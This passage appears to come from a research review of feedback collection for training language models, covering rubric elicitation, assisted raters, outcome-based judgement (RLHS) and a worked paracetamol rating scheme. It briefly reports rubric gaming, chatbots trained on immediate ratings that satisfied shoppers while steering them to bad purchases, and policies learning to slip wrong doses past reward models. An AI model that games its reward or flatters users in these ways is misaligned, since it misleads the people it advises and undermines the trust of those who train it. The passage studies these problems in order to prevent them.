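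Some discovered features should not become items. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggest that raters disliked the emphasis because it had nothing to do with the question. An item that penalised any mention of sustainability would also penalise a good answer about recycling.

The method has a more basic limit for finding errors. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical representations probably don't capture correctness. It can reveal that people like bullet points, but not that they chose the wrong dose. (Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, also turn choices into written principles, but by prompting a language model.)

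*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds rubric criteria during training, using a model's comparisons instead of people's. At each step, o3-mini compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control model, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria and checks for signs of rubric gaming. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight criteria with positive weights.

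The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each kind of rubric. Model judges decided the win rates on two benchmarks:

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
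| Plus criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Comparing responses produced more useful criteria than reading them one at a time. But the gain over human-written rubrics shrank from about eight points to about three after correcting for response length, so longer responses may explain much of the original gain.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error an incomplete rubric causes in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding criteria lowers this limit only if they belong in the rubric and have the right weights. Some of the new criteria are hard to check, such as one requiring a chemical synthesis to be plausible, well grounded and justified at every step. o3-mini also has to base each criterion on a difference between the responses, so it won't find an error that both share.

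### Helping raters see errors

Experts can judge claims that other raters can't, even when those raters can search the web, but experts make mistakes too. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, despite having unrestricted web access and spending over half an hour per question. The writers aimed for questions that outsiders would miss, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary prompts.

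Experts also differ in how strictly they rate. In the translation study, professionals using a detailed error-marking method found 0.53 errors per passage, while those in the original evaluation found 3.37. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of annotators.

Fact-checking tools help with easier claims. In a 2023 study of crowd workers, Chenglei Si and colleagues compared passages from a search tool with explanations written by ChatGPT. Each raised the workers' accuracy from roughly 60% to a little under 75%, and the explanations were quicker to use. But they relied on ChatGPT too much when its explanation was wrong.

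Model-written critiques can help raters but have a similar drawback. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found that critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. When Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested critic models on code, the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

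In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such help. GPT-4 marked likely errors, and professional translators corrected the marks before scoring the passage. The researchers also planted errors and left them unmarked.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
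| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Planted errors that raters marked | 56% | 71% |
| Passages that scored lower with a planted error | 86% | 76% |

Time per marked error fell by more than half, mostly because raters marked more errors. Time per passage fell by only a tenth. Raters who saw suggestions were more likely to mark a planted error but less likely to lower the score because of it. The drop in average scores could mean that GPT-4 found real errors or that its highlights made the translations look worse.

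Raters also agreed with each other more when shown suggestions, but that alone doesn't make their ratings more valid, since raters who copy the same chatbot also agree more. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that suggestions raised both agreement and accuracy, so the extra agreement there didn't come only from copied errors. A team can test how closely raters follow suggestions by deliberately making some wrong and leaving others out.

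### Judging after the consequences

Even with help, users can't know at the time of rating whether advice will work out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore delayed the judgement. Its chatbots advised shoppers who had a requirement, such as an 8K television, but couldn't see the products' features. One chatbot learned from judgements made straight after the conversation. The other learned from judgements made after a language model had simulated the shopper's decision and whether the product met the requirement. A language model also gave all the training feedback, but 200 people tested the finished chatbots.

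| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1 for usefulness, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both chatbots, so it did not reflect the difference in outcomes.

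Simulated outcomes protect against persuasive wording because the simulator works from the product's features, not the chatbot's claims. But if the simulator is wrong about the product, training rewards bad advice. Shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing new, so this hindsight wouldn't expose a chatbot that wrongly talks people out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues note that advice with complex, long-term effects would need a more adaptive simulation. Waiting for real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors, but it takes time, and sound advice can still turn out badly by chance.

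### A worked instrument for a health question

The following instrument is an illustration that nobody has tested. Its numbers are invented, apart from the dosing limits.

A user writes, "I'm 35, healthy and have a bad headache. How many 500 mg paracetamol tablets can I take today?" Before rating begins, a pharmacist writes a reference sheet that gives the limits as one or two tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours. The policy produces three answers: a fluent one that allows twelve tablets a day, a plain one with the right limits, and a friendly one with the right limits.

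| Step | Who answers | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two pharmacists, separately | "Copy each dose, interval and limit in the response. Does each agree with the reference sheet?" | All agree; at least one disagrees; none given |
| 2 | The same pharmacists | "Could this user come to serious harm by following the response exactly?" | No; yes, because of this sentence |
| 3 | Ten members of the public per response | "According to this response, what is the most you may take in 24 hours?" | A number; it doesn't say |
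| 4 | Five other members of the public | "Which response would help you more if you had asked this question?" | Much better; slightly better; no difference |
| 5 | The same five people | "What made the difference?" | A written reason |

Steps 1 and 2 form the gate. A response fails if it gives a wrong figure or could cause serious harm. A third pharmacist settles disagreements. Only responses that pass go to the public, who see them in random order at step 4. The written reasons don't affect the reward, but the team reads them to find missing items.

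reward = 0 if the response fails

reward = 1 + (u + p) / 2 if it passes

Here u is the share of readers at step 3 who give the limit on the sheet. The preference score p is the average of the answers at step 4, counting "much better" as 1, "slightly better" as 0.75, "no difference" as 0.5, "slightly worse" as 0.25 and "much worse" as 0. If no other response passes, p is 0.5.

| Response | Gate | u | p | Reward |
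|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, wrong dose | Fail | – | – | 0 |
| Plain, correct | Pass | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.65 |
| Friendly, correct | Pass | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.70 |

The fluent answer gets no credit for its style, while the friendly one still gets credit for being pleasant. About 0.7% of wrong doses will get through if each pharmacist independently catches 95% of them. Step 3 is a second check, because readers of the fluent answer will write "twelve". That makes u zero, limits the reward to 1.5 and alerts the team. An answer that only says "Ask a pharmacist" gets the same treatment.

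The team should train two models rather than a single reward model that predicts this score. The first should predict whether a response fails the gate, and the second should score the responses that pass. The reward is zero whenever the predicted risk of failure exceeds a fixed limit, such as 2%. A single model would predict an average score, so a fluent answer that would otherwise score 1.9 but has a 20% risk of a wrong dose would get 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52, which is higher than the 1.45 of a reliably correct answer. Pharmacists still have to check new responses during training, because the policy may learn to give wrong doses that the first model misses.

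### Matching the question to the property

| Property | Kind of question the evidence favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | A yes/no item for each rule, used as a gate if a breach is serious | Raters can check many rules in the text, and overall votes can favour breaches, as on LMArena |
| Factual accuracy | An item with a verified reference answer, or an expert's check | Crowd workers missed most factual errors in assertive text |
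| Freedom from contradiction | An item that asks raters to quote the conflicting statements | Two annotators often flagged different contradictions |
| Tone | A comparison that describes the intended reader | Agreement was poor on yes/no items about tone, and a comparison needs no shared threshold |
| Usefulness | A comparison by likely users, after the outcome if possible | Immediate satisfaction hid a large difference in outcomes in Liang and colleagues' study |
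| Originality | An open comparison by people who know the field | Little direct evidence, but a fixed list can't describe an idea that nobody expected |
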